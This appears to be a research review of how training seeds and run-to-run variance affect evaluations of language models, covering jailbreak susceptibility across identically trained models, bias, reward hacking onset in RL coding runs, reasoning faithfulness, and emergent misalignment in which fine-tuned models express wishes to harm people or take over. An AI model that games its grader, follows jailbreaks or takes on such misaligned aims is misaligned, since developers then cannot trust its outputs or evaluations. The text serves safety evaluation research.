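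Jordan tested whether seeds that do well on some test images also do well on others. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths and split the 10,000 test images into two halves. After 64 passes through the training data, the networks averaged 94.42 percent accuracy, and some exceeded 95. But the best quarter of networks on one half of the images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. The best network on the first half was not above average on the second.

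The networks' mistakes were almost independent. For example, 36.2 percent of the networks classified one difficult image correctly, and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. If these successes were independent, 21.97 percent of the networks would have classified both correctly, and 21.83 percent did. When this holds for all images, each network's score is the sum of thousands of independent chance outcomes, and no network is better than another in general.

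If a network's mistakes on different images were independent, accuracy would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.145 points. Jordan measured 0.149. He derived a formula that uses this small excess to estimate how much accuracy would vary between runs on an unlimited supply of similar images. The estimated standard deviation was 0.033 points, and for ImageNet it was 0.034.

He also proved a formula for the variance of the networks' scores on tests where each question has two possible answers. It assumes that the networks are equally good and that they are calibrated as a group, meaning that an answer chosen by 30 percent of them is right about 30 percent of the time. The variance is then the error rate divided by twice the number of questions. This matches the earlier formula q/(2n) for the noise that separates two models, if the models disagree as often as each makes a mistake.

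However, Jordan found large real differences in networks that had trained only briefly and in some fine-tuned language models. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model, 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. In the table, reliability is the share of score variance that comes from real differences.

| Training | Standard deviation of scores | Standard deviation of true accuracy | Reliability |
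|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.15 | 0.033 | 5% |
| Fine-tuning BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| Fine-tuning BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

According to the winner's curse formulas, keeping the best of 16 seeds would improve true accuracy by about 0.01 points in the second row and 3.4 points in the last. The 3.4 figure is probably too high, because BERT-large's scores could differ by more than 15 points, which suggests that a few very bad runs widened the spread.

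Madaan's 7-billion-weight models show both patterns. If mistakes are independent, the standard deviation across seeds can't exceed the standard error of a single score. The standard deviation was well below that limit on COPA, HumanEval, ARC-C and HellaSwag, so chance could explain all the variation on those benchmarks. On BIG-Bench Hard it was above the limit, which implies real differences with a standard deviation of at least 0.7 points. The models may differ in reasoning, or just in how well they handle the benchmark's various answer formats. On TriviaQA it exceeded the limit by too little to interpret with ten models.

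### Equal scores, different skills

Jordan's argument applies to new data of the same kind as the training data. Other researchers had already shown that models with equal scores on such data could differ greatly on unfamiliar kinds of data.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training data and the initial weights of a small final layer. On new examples like those in the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and pairs of models agreed on an average of 93.1 percent of them.

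McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs that a model can't judge correctly just by checking for shared words. For example, "The judge thanked the clerk" doesn't imply "The clerk thanked the judge." On pairs like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. Some models had learned to treat shared words as a sign of implication, while others made some use of word order.

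The better and worse generalizers seem to be separate solutions rather than points on a smooth scale. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that follow-up research on the same 100 models found the two groups in different basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Developers who look only at that score get an arbitrary one of these models, even when the procedure could have produced one that also works well elsewhere.

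D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from flaws that the training data causes in every model. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Retraining it with a new seed wouldn't help, because using the marks improves the score on the training data. With underspecification, training can reach either a good or a bad solution, and the seed can determine which.

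They looked for underspecification with stress tests, which check a model on particular groups of people, on changed types of data, or on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. Models with nearly equal scores on standard tests behaved differently on these stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Changing the seed was enough to produce these differences.

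Both views can be right because a skill that varies a lot between seeds may hardly affect the average score. Suppose sentences with reversed word order make up 0.5 percent of a familiar test. A model that gets 66 percent of them right will score only 0.33 percentage points higher overall than one that gets none right. Models trained with different seeds learn mostly the same things and differ in skills that the training data rarely tests.

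Jordan's own results support this explanation. The real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. He found greater variation on all three sets of pictures that differed clearly from the training data, but did not know why.

Developers choosing a seed may learn almost nothing from the best score on familiar questions, but can learn a lot from testing a specific skill that varies between seeds. They could easily have ranked McCoy's models by accuracy on reversed sentences, but could not have identified the better ones from the standard test.

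BERT is far smaller than current models, and its particular word-order mistakes are now mainly of historical interest, but the newer studies found a similar pattern. Yamaguchi's grammar results changed direction between seeds while the general improvement persisted, and most of the problems in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's low-scoring run were in logic and answer format.

### From small models to frontier models

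Frontier models, the most capable current systems, are much larger than any model in these repeated pretraining experiments. Madaan's models had 7 billion weights and were trained on 210 billion tokens, while the K2 Team's largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining alone.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining seeds matter less as models grow. Fehlauer's larger models converged faster, and in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, the standard deviation across training seeds fell from 0.41 points at 1.34 billion weights to 0.09 points at 3.33 billion. The second comparison is weak because a standard deviation from three runs can easily be off by a factor of several. Van der Wal and colleagues also found that measures of how models represent grammar and meaning followed very similar paths at all five sizes.

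Rare failures are harder to predict from small models. The only two unstable runs among van der Wal's fifty were at the largest size, 410 million weights, so a team that stopped at 160 million would have seen none. Phases learned from most of the smaller sizes did help identify the two unstable runs, but only when the researchers had a nearly complete set of checkpoints from those runs.

Experiments on small models also can't measure how much seeds affect skills those models lack. Many of the models in these studies scored at chance on harder benchmarks, where score differences between seeds are weak evidence of differences in ability. Skills can also appear suddenly. Madaan and colleagues trained one model with 13 billion weights, and its MMLU score jumped after about 800 billion tokens. A single run can't show whether the seed affects when such a jump happens. If it does, two runs could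 differ greatly at the same checkpoint and become similar again later.

Run-to-run variance in post-training is more relevant for frontier developers, because they can afford to repeat that stage. The fine-tuning experiments show that this variance can be large, but they involve supervised training on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so an early difference between runs also changes their later training data. Estimates from supervised fine-tuning may therefore be too low for reinforcement learning.

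## Repeated runs: how much safety behavior depends on the seed

Developers usually test the safety of one trained model and treat the result as a property of its data and training recipe. This is valid only if another run of the same recipe would produce a model that behaves the same way. In small language models, repeating pretraining on the same data with a different seed changes which harmful requests the model answers almost as much as changing the data does.

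### The 150-model experiment

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained in the same way fail on the same jailbreaks. They took 75 pretrained models, each with 1 billion weights, from DataDecide, a public collection. The models cover 25 data recipes (ways of choosing and filtering the pretraining text), with three pretraining seeds per recipe. The researchers gave every model the same safety post-training twice, using two seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

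Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A language model judge labeled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that were not refusals. Its profile is the set of its failure rates on all the prompts.

The researchers compared profiles by their correlation, which is high if both models fail most often on the same prompts. But a failure rate estimated from 20 answers has a standard error of 11 percentage points if the true rate is 50 percent, and this noise would lower the correlation even between two copies of one model. To correct for it, the researchers compared each model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones. This gave the profile's reliability, which is the share of the variation between prompts that doesn't come from luck in the 20 answers. They then divided the measured correlation by the square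 root of the product of the two models' reliabilities. For example, a measured correlation of 0.80 between two profiles with reliabilities of 0.95 becomes 0.80/0.95, or 0.84.

The table shows averages for three kinds of model pair. For the third column, the researchers took the 10% of prompts on which one model failed most often and divided the other model's failure rate on those prompts by the first model's. The last column shows how often a prompt that made one model fail at least 90% of the time did the same to the other.

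| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Relative failure rate on the first model's worst prompts | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and new data lowered it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes.

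Models with nothing in common still have a correlation of 0.779 because nearly all of them refuse the plainest requests and comply when given the strongest jailbreaks. On a subset of prompts that combined 91 known jailbreak templates with 300 requests, the researchers subtracted the average effect of each template and each request. The gap between pairs that shared a pretraining run and pairs that shared only data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Models from the same run are therefore also more alike in which combinations of template and request work on them.

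Most jailbreaks still work on a new run, though somewhat less often. The ranking of attacks is much less consistent between runs. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in 67 percent of model pairs from the same pretraining run, but in 27 percent of pairs that shared only data. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed 25 percent of the time on a model from another run and 2 percent of the time on a model that differed only in its post-training seed.

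A model's profile is distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. The researchers compared the profile of one post-trained model from each of the 75 runs with the other 75 profiles and picked the most similar. The match came from the right run every time, and 98 percent of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts.

### How often a model fails, and what a good seed could gain

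Correlation ignores differences in the average, so two models can be weak on the same prompts even if one fails more often overall. The researchers therefore analyzed each model's average failure rate separately. The data recipe explained 49 percent of the variance between models, the pretraining run 32 percent, and the post-training seed 19 percent. These shares are imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of 12 to 70 percent for the data recipe. But data seems to matter a lot for how often a model fails, and much less for which prompts it fails on.

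A single model gives a poor estimate of even a data recipe's average failure rate. The recipes' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and estimating a recipe's average from one model had a standard error of 3.4 points. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them in the opposite order from the six-model averages 23.4 percent of the time. Using three pretraining runs per recipe reduces the standard error to 2.0 points. If the rates follow bell curves, that would cut the share of wrong orderings to about 16 percent.

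Those figures also give a rough idea of what developers could gain by choosing a seed. If the variance behind the 3.4-point standard deviation splits 32 to 19 between pretraining runs and post-training seeds, their separate standard deviations are about 2.7 and 2.1 points. Keeping the best of 16 post-training seeds would then lower the failure rate by about 3.7 points (1.77 × 2.1), from an average of about 53 percent on the judge's scale. The winner's curse would account for little of that gain on these prompts, because 20 answers to each of 3,212 prompts leave a sampling error of at most about 0.2 points. The candidates might rank differently on another set of jailbreaks.

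But all 16 candidates would inherit nearly the same weak spots from their shared pretraining run. Choosing among them can make refusals more common overall, but it can hardly change which prompts are most likely to get through. Developers who want a model with different weak spots need another pretraining run. In this experiment, pretraining a 1-billion-weight model took about 745 hours on one chip, compared with about 30 for post-training.

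Because post-trained models are similar, developers can test one candidate thoroughly and expect most of its weaknesses to appear in the others. This may not hold if they change the post-training data, since the two seeds changed only the order of that data.

### Repeating a run from the same seed

The researchers also pretrained one of the DataDecide models twice more from its original seed, with the same initial weights and data order. If the seed determined the model's weaknesses, these reruns would have matched the original about as closely as two post-trained versions of a single run match each other.

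The three runs that shared a seed were only slightly more alike than runs with different seeds. After post-training, models from the same-seed runs had an average correlation of 0.844. For this data recipe, the figure was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from a single run, so sharing a seed closed only 18 percent of the gap between those two figures. But on harmless prompts, the same-seed runs were less alike than runs with different seeds, at 0.819 compared with 0.851.

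The chips caused the runs to separate almost immediately. In a short test with three runs from the same seed, nearly all the groups of weights differed by a few parts per million after one step, and the difference grew to about 2 percent after 100 steps. By step 2,500 of 69,369, the first full rerun was already 86 percent as far from the original as runs from different seeds usually are from each other. The two reruns used the same hardware and software and still had a correlation of only 0.851 with each other, so moving to other hardware wasn't the main cause.

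In two further runs, the researchers separated the effects of the initial weights and the data order. The correlation was 0.822 between models that shared only the initial weights, 0.822 between models that shared only the data order, and 0.823 between models that shared neither.

If a seed happens to produce an unusually safe model, developers have to keep that model's weights, because training again from the same seed will probably produce a model with different weaknesses. Fully repeatable calculations would prevent this only as long as the data, code and hardware stayed the same. Developers who test one model and then pretrain its replacement need to repeat the safety tests, even if they haven't changed the recipe or the seed.

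### The judge, the safety data and model size

The automated judge missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 52.8 percent, but an audit of its labels lowered the estimate to 27.8 percent. If it made the same mistakes on similar answers, it could also have exaggerated the similarity between models from the same run. Two of the researchers therefore labeled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. Models from the same run correlated more strongly than models from different runs, by 0.156 using the human labels and 0.203 using the judge's labels on the same answers. Neither figure includes the noise correction. The gap seems real but may be smaller than the judge's labels indicate, and the interval for the human figure is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294.

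When the researchers replaced the safety examples in the first stage of post-training with ones from other public sources, the gap hardly changed. It was 0.204 for models with 150 million weights, 0.211 for 300 million and 0.171 for 1 billion. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and all the models had similar designs and went through the same overall post-training method.

Nobody has repeated the experiment on models close to the size of commercial ones. It requires several complete pretraining runs on the same data, and each of Madaan's ten 7-billion-weight runs took about 15,000 chip-hours. With only three pretraining runs per recipe, the experiment also provides little evidence about rare outcomes, such as one run in 50 that ends up far less safe than the rest.

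### Harmfulness after fine-tuning

Many developers only fine-tune a model that someone else pretrained. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets that contained nothing about safety. They ran each combination of model and dataset with five seeds, saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each checkpoint fulfilled.

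Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination and with every seed, but the size of the increase varied by seed. The 1-billion-parameter model's harmfulness score after four passes varied most, from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. Five draws from a normal distribution typically span 2.3 standard deviations, so this range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. The typical standard deviation across seeds is probably smaller, because this was the widest range among many comparisons and some of it came from randomness in the models' answers.

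Seeds mattered less in an experiment that trained models to resist jailbreaks. *DACE* (2026) compared two safety training methods on a 7-billion-weight model, with three seeds for each. On four jailbreak tests, attack success rates had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 1.6 points across seeds, while the methods' averages differed by 2.4 to 12.8 points. A single run of each would probably have identified the better method. Seeds may have mattered more in Fraser's results because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't directly penalize unsafe answers, as safety training does. *DACE* reports average success rates, though, and models with similar averages could still fail on different prompts.

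Very small models can vary much more. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish language model with 151 million weights, whose released recipe was trained with three seeds on identical data. The three resulting models failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials on a test about the model's identity. That spread was as large as the differences between recipes, so a lucky seed could easily have looked like an improvement in the data.

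### Randomness in training and in sampling answers

Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time without any change in its weights. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Researchers also call the number that fixes these random picks a "seed", but it is unrelated to the seed of the training run.

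Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this effect in four models with 7 billion to 12 billion weights. Each model answered each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Across all 20 answers, 18 to 28 percent of requests got more than one label, depending on the model. Across the five answers at a temperature of 1, 13 to 24 percent did. Even at a temperature of 0, 5 to 12 percent did, which Larsen attributes to tiny differences in the chips' calculations and to inconsistency in the judge.

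Most requests that got mixed answers still had a clear majority. Only 7 to 12 percent had fewer than 16 of their 20 answers in the most common category. For one model, a single answer matched the majority label 92.5 percent of the time. Requests involving copyrighted text were by far the least stable, probably because it is less clear whether the model should refuse them.

Developers can reduce sampling error by collecting more answers from one model, but that doesn't show how a retrained model would behave. In the 150-model experiment, the error from relying on one trained model was far larger than the sampling error. A narrow margin of error from repeated sampling can therefore make a safety result look more general than it is.

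Some researchers resample answers from the same model anyway, because retraining costs too much. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on a method for making models safer and more helpful, generated five sets of answers to 50 prompts from each of two trained models. Harmlessness barely changed between the sets. The paper explains that this measures sampling variance, not training variance. Fraser's team separated the two by testing one fine-tuned model five times and separately comparing five fine-tuned models at temperature zero.

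### Bias measures

Bias scores can also vary widely between seeds. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, examined five pretraining runs of BERT. For each of 923 professions, they divided the model's probability for "he" by its probability for "she" in a sentence such as "[blank] is a nurse." Scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 between runs.

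Tang and Jiang also followed RoBERTa after its loss had leveled off. The ratio kept changing between checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 21 to 95 percent of its average, depending on the profession. Developers who choose between late checkpoints by their loss may therefore also be unknowingly choosing between different gender associations. But Tang and Jiang warn that scores from such simple sentences don't directly predict how biased a model will be in use.

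*The MultiBERTs* (2021) used a more practical task, in which fine-tuned models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The measure of gender bias averaged 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.11 across pretraining seeds. Variation from fine-tuning alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.05. In follow-up tests with more fine-tuning runs, one pretraining seed still differed clearly from the others. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found different stereotype scores among five identically trained BERT models, which they gave as one example of underspecification.

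Pretraining also had more influence than fine-tuning on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two pretrained models, with 7 billion and 11 billion weights, on each other's instruction data as well as their own. They used three seeds for each combination and measured 32 biases. The seed caused some variation, but models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. The two pretrained models differed in design and data as well as in their random choices, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

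Some bias measures can be stable across seeds. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measured how fine-tuning shifted a model's internal representations of social groups. Across three seeds, the standard deviation was only 0.003 on both datasets. However, stable internal measurements don't guarantee stable behavior, and all three runs started from the same pretrained model.

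Speech recognition provides the clearest recent example of a hidden difference between seeds. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a pretrained speech model using 460 hours of recordings. They varied the training seed and how strongly the model compressed the audio, then measured how much its error rate differed between demographic groups. In a balanced comparison of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed explained 85.3 percent of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression explained 8.3 percent. For gaps by age and gender, compression explained about 90 percent and the seed less than 10.

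At one compression level, the researchers trained six models that differed only in their seeds. On new recordings similar to the training data, the models' error rates were within 0.04 points of one another. On a more varied public collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model with the best validation score did worst. Selecting a model by its validation score could therefore favor an unfair model as easily as a fair one.

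More and broader data reduced the effect. With 460 hours of recordings, changing the seed produced more variation than compression did in 23 of 30 comparisons of fairness measures. With 960 hours, which included more difficult speech, it did so in only 6 of 30.

### Reward hacking and faithful reasoning

Reinforcement learning runs with the same recipe can also produce models that behave differently. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding tasks with known flaws, using models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights. They recorded the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks.

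The onset varied so much between runs that even five runs gave only a rough estimate of the median. For each of eight recipes, Deng and colleagues trained the larger model ten times, then repeatedly used five of the runs to predict the median onset in the other five. The predictions were off by 24 percent on average. The researchers also ranked the recipes by onset in each half, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.67. A simulation fitted to runs of the smaller model did better, with an error of 11 percent and a correlation of 0.85.

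Despite the variation between runs, four orderings of the training problems that the researchers designed and chose with the simulation's help delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 97 percent compared with four standard orderings. But a step that was safe in one run may still come after the onset in another, so developers choosing checkpoints need to look for hacking in each run instead of reusing a stopping point.

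When hacking is already common before reinforcement learning begins, the seed may have little influence on whether it becomes dominant. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the initial model hacked in 56 percent of its answers. After a short period of reinforcement learning, the average across five seeds was 98 percent. The share of correct answers fell from 31 to 2 percent, even though the grader accepted nearly all answers. Hacking increased with every seed, so choosing among the five final models would not have avoided the problem.

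The seed can also affect whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it makes decisions, which matters to developers who read that reasoning to look for deception. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how much a model's actions depended on its reasoning, using three seeds for each of two reward schemes. When training rewarded only accuracy, the scores were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. When it also rewarded faithful reasoning, they were +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The accuracy-only scores differed from each other by more than the two schemes' averages did, so a team that trained only once with each scheme could have mistaken a chance difference for an effect of the reward. Researchers have also seen broader misalignment appear with one fine-tuning seed and not another.

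## Experiments that choose a checkpoint or version and test the choice

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and its answers began to express a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. If the misalignment appears only late in a run, developers could avoid it by using an earlier checkpoint.

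### Stopping before misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested this idea on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, using two seeds, and trained control versions on secure code. One pass through the data took about 40 steps. They say they saved a checkpoint every five steps, but most of the steps in their results are multiples of four.

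To measure alignment, Schreiber and Goldstein had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences three times. One began "When my existence is threatened, I would". A language model judge scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly lower than its secure-code version (p < 0.05). The secure-code version serves as a control because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment somewhat.

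Two models became misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one seed. Six never did, and one had no result for its second seed. The table shows the five models that became misaligned. The gap is how far the insecure-code version scored below its control at the end of training. Task skill is how much of the model's final ability to write insecure code it already had at the chosen checkpoint.

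| Model | Seed | Final gap (points) | Latest checkpoint without a significant gap | Task skill at that checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 3.06 | Step 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 4.42 | Step 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | Step 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 1.21 | Step 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 0.99 (not significant) | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 2.06 | Step 28 | 87.2% |
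| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 100 | 1.34 (not significant) | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 2.29 | Step 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 100 | 0.34 (not significant) | – | – |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 1.00 | Step 32 | 100% |

In five of the seven affected runs, an earlier checkpoint kept at least 90 percent of the task skill without detectable misalignment. In the other two, developers would have had to give up 13 or 25 percent of the skill.

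The three models with mixed results are weaker evidence of a seed effect than they seem. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance with its first seed (p = 0.051). DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a larger gap in its "unaffected" run than Qwen3-235B had in either affected run. The p-values for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base imply a standard error of about 1 point for each gap, so the 0.95-point difference between its seeds could easily be noise.

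The seed seemed to affect when misalignment became detectable. Qwen3-235B showed no significant gap at step 24 with one seed but was already misaligned by then with the other. As with the onset of reward hacking, a stopping point that was safe in one run would have been too late in another.

### How safe the chosen checkpoints were

Schreiber and Goldstein chose each checkpoint by working backward from the end of the run and accepting the first one whose gap had a p-value of at least 0.05. But a gap can be real without being statistically significant. The final Llama-3.1-70B model from the first seed passes this test, even though its gap was almost as large as the one that made Qwen3-235B count as misaligned. Scoring fewer completions also makes a checkpoint more likely to pass, because a significant gap is then harder to find.

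Testing one checkpoint after another until one passes also makes a mistaken pass more likely. Developers could guard against this by scoring the chosen checkpoint on new sentences and requiring the gap to be reliably smaller than a limit set in advance.

The problem hardly affects DeepSeek-V3.1's first run, which is the clearest case. The gap in that run stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew quickly, so a stricter rule would probably have picked a similar checkpoint.

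A checkpoint can also pass one safety test and fail another. Schreiber and Goldstein separately measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 runs, and in 11 of them an earlier checkpoint avoided the drop while keeping 99 percent of the task skill on average. One of the two exceptions was the affected run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, whose last checkpoint without a significant loss of truthfulness was step 3, when it had learned only 5.9 percent of the task. So the checkpoint at step 36, which counts as one of the five successes, was already less truthful than its control.

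Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether early stopping prevents misalignment or only hides it by giving two of the models system prompts designed to bring out bad behavior, such as an instruction to be evil. With that instruction, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the secure-code control and 74 percent for the fully trained model. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much more like its fully trained version. Under three such prompts, it gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 percent of the time, compared with 52 to 53 percent for the fully trained model and 21 to 27 percent for the control. The Qwen3-235B checkpoint chosen using the ordinary test looked safe but had probably already learned much of the bad behavior.

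Early stopping also failed when the training task was close to what the test measured. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the same 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned. On average, the last checkpoint without a significant gap came after only 39 percent of the improvement in training loss, and none came after 90 percent.

### Lower learning rates and competing findings

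OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave Schreiber and Goldstein only the final model, so they couldn't choose among checkpoints of GPT-4o. Instead they trained it with 3 percent of the default learning rate. The alignment gap shrank by 76.5 percent, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7 percent of its task skill. A lower learning rate moves the weights less over the same number of steps, so it may work for the same reason as stopping early. They tried only this one reduced rate, so it's unclear how sensitive the result is to the exact value.

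*BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrains some of a model's internal features during fine-tuning to prevent emergent misalignment. This defense worked for one pass through the data, but it also weakened with longer training, and misalignment returned. That supports the view that overtraining is part of the cause.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for better-aligned models among runs that had learned the training data equally well, and found none. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice using different learning rate schedules, then searched for pairs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest such advantage shrank steadily as they used more evaluation samples, which suggests that most of it was noise.

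In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment increased as training loss fell. Early stopping can still work if a model becomes good enough at the task well before its loss stops improving, because the later steps then make its outputs resemble the training data more closely without adding useful skill. But developers who need the lowest possible loss have little reason, based on these results, to expect a safer candidate at the same loss. Zhang and colleagues tested the different schedules on only one model and one dataset, so other settings or seeds might still produce a safer candidate.

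Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust emergent misalignment is. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. It became misaligned on the risky advice, seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and then resisted becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. The results come from one model and mainly one dataset, but they are a reason to check that a checkpoint passes because of the content of its answers and not their length or style. They don't contradict Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that a model can change late in training.

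### Choosing checkpoints with small validation sets

Capability scores can also mislead developers who choose among checkpoints. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning on language models, describes choosing checkpoints by their scores on 36 questions. At a true accuracy near 50 percent, such a score has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Scoring models on 500 samples instead lowered the apparent peaks by 7 to 11 points and showed that neighboring checkpoints differed by less than the noise. The exact drop is uncertain because the paper reports two different 500-sample averages for one model, 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and doesn't settle which to trust.

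Using more validation questions helps, but it may not help enough to beat simply keeping the final checkpoint. Chang and colleagues, whose fine-tuning runs showed how selection gains vanish on new questions, also varied the size of the validation set. In 60 runs on mathematics, they chose each run's checkpoint in one of three ways and measured its accuracy on separate test questions. They picked the checkpoint with the most correct answers, the one whose answers most often matched the most common answer among all the run's checkpoints (which requires no answer key), or the one with the lowest validation loss.

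| Method | Gain from using about 310 validation examples instead of 32 | Advantage over the final checkpoint with about 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Most correct answers | +0.32 points | +0.01 points |
| Most agreement with other checkpoints | +0.29 points | +0.15 points |
| Lowest validation loss | +0.05 points | −0.70 points |

In the last column, the disadvantage of choosing by loss is distinguishable from zero, but neither advantage is. A team that compared only choosing by loss with choosing by correct answers would correctly conclude that the latter is better, but might wrongly conclude that it also improves on keeping the final checkpoint. The researchers found the same pattern in 12 new runs on commonsense questions, with up to 1,024 validation questions. Across the 19 individual mathematical setups, choosing by correct answers beat the final checkpoint in 9 and lost to it in 10.

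A small validation set can work well if the candidates differ enough in quality. In *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on reducing the number of judgments needed to compare language models, 64 prompts were enough to pick the apparent best checkpoint in 71 of 72 trials, with the best determined from many more answers to 64 other prompts. Judging by the number of answers, each training seed had only four candidates, so this was much easier than choosing among ten or more nearly equal checkpoints. All 72 trials also came from only three seeds.

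A validation set can also contain less independent evidence than its number of questions suggests. In *TrialJev*, Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains (2026) trained models to judge whether patients were eligible for clinical trials. Their development set had 2,233 patient-trial pairs but only 15 patients. One of their two largest models scored 1.1 points higher than the other on this set, but 0.9 points lower on a test set with 50 patients. Pairs that involve the same patient tend to produce related errors, so adding trials per patient helps less than adding patients.

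### When models rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured how the winner's curse builds up when a system repeatedly chooses among its own changes, in this case changes to its instructions rather than its weights. In each round, a Qwen model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote up to four new versions. Under the "greedy" rule, the system kept the best new version if it scored any higher than the current one. The system reused the same selection questions every round, while the researchers tracked its true progress on 600 others.

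The main study used a design fixed in advance, with four combinations of model and task and eight seeds for each. With 16 selection questions, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On one task, sorting messages from bank customers, selection scores rose by 12.5 points with 16 questions, while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

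Larger selection sets sometimes led to better instructions as well as less inflated scores. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that sorted questions by the kind of answer they called for gained 24.2 points of held-out accuracy with 256 selection questions, compared with 13.7 points with 16. Larger sets had no clear benefit on school mathematics, where no version of the procedure gained more than about 3 points.

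Reported gains were especially misleading when the starting instruction was already good. In four runs per task with a newer model, the reported gains for systems using 16 questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points on the two classification tasks, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

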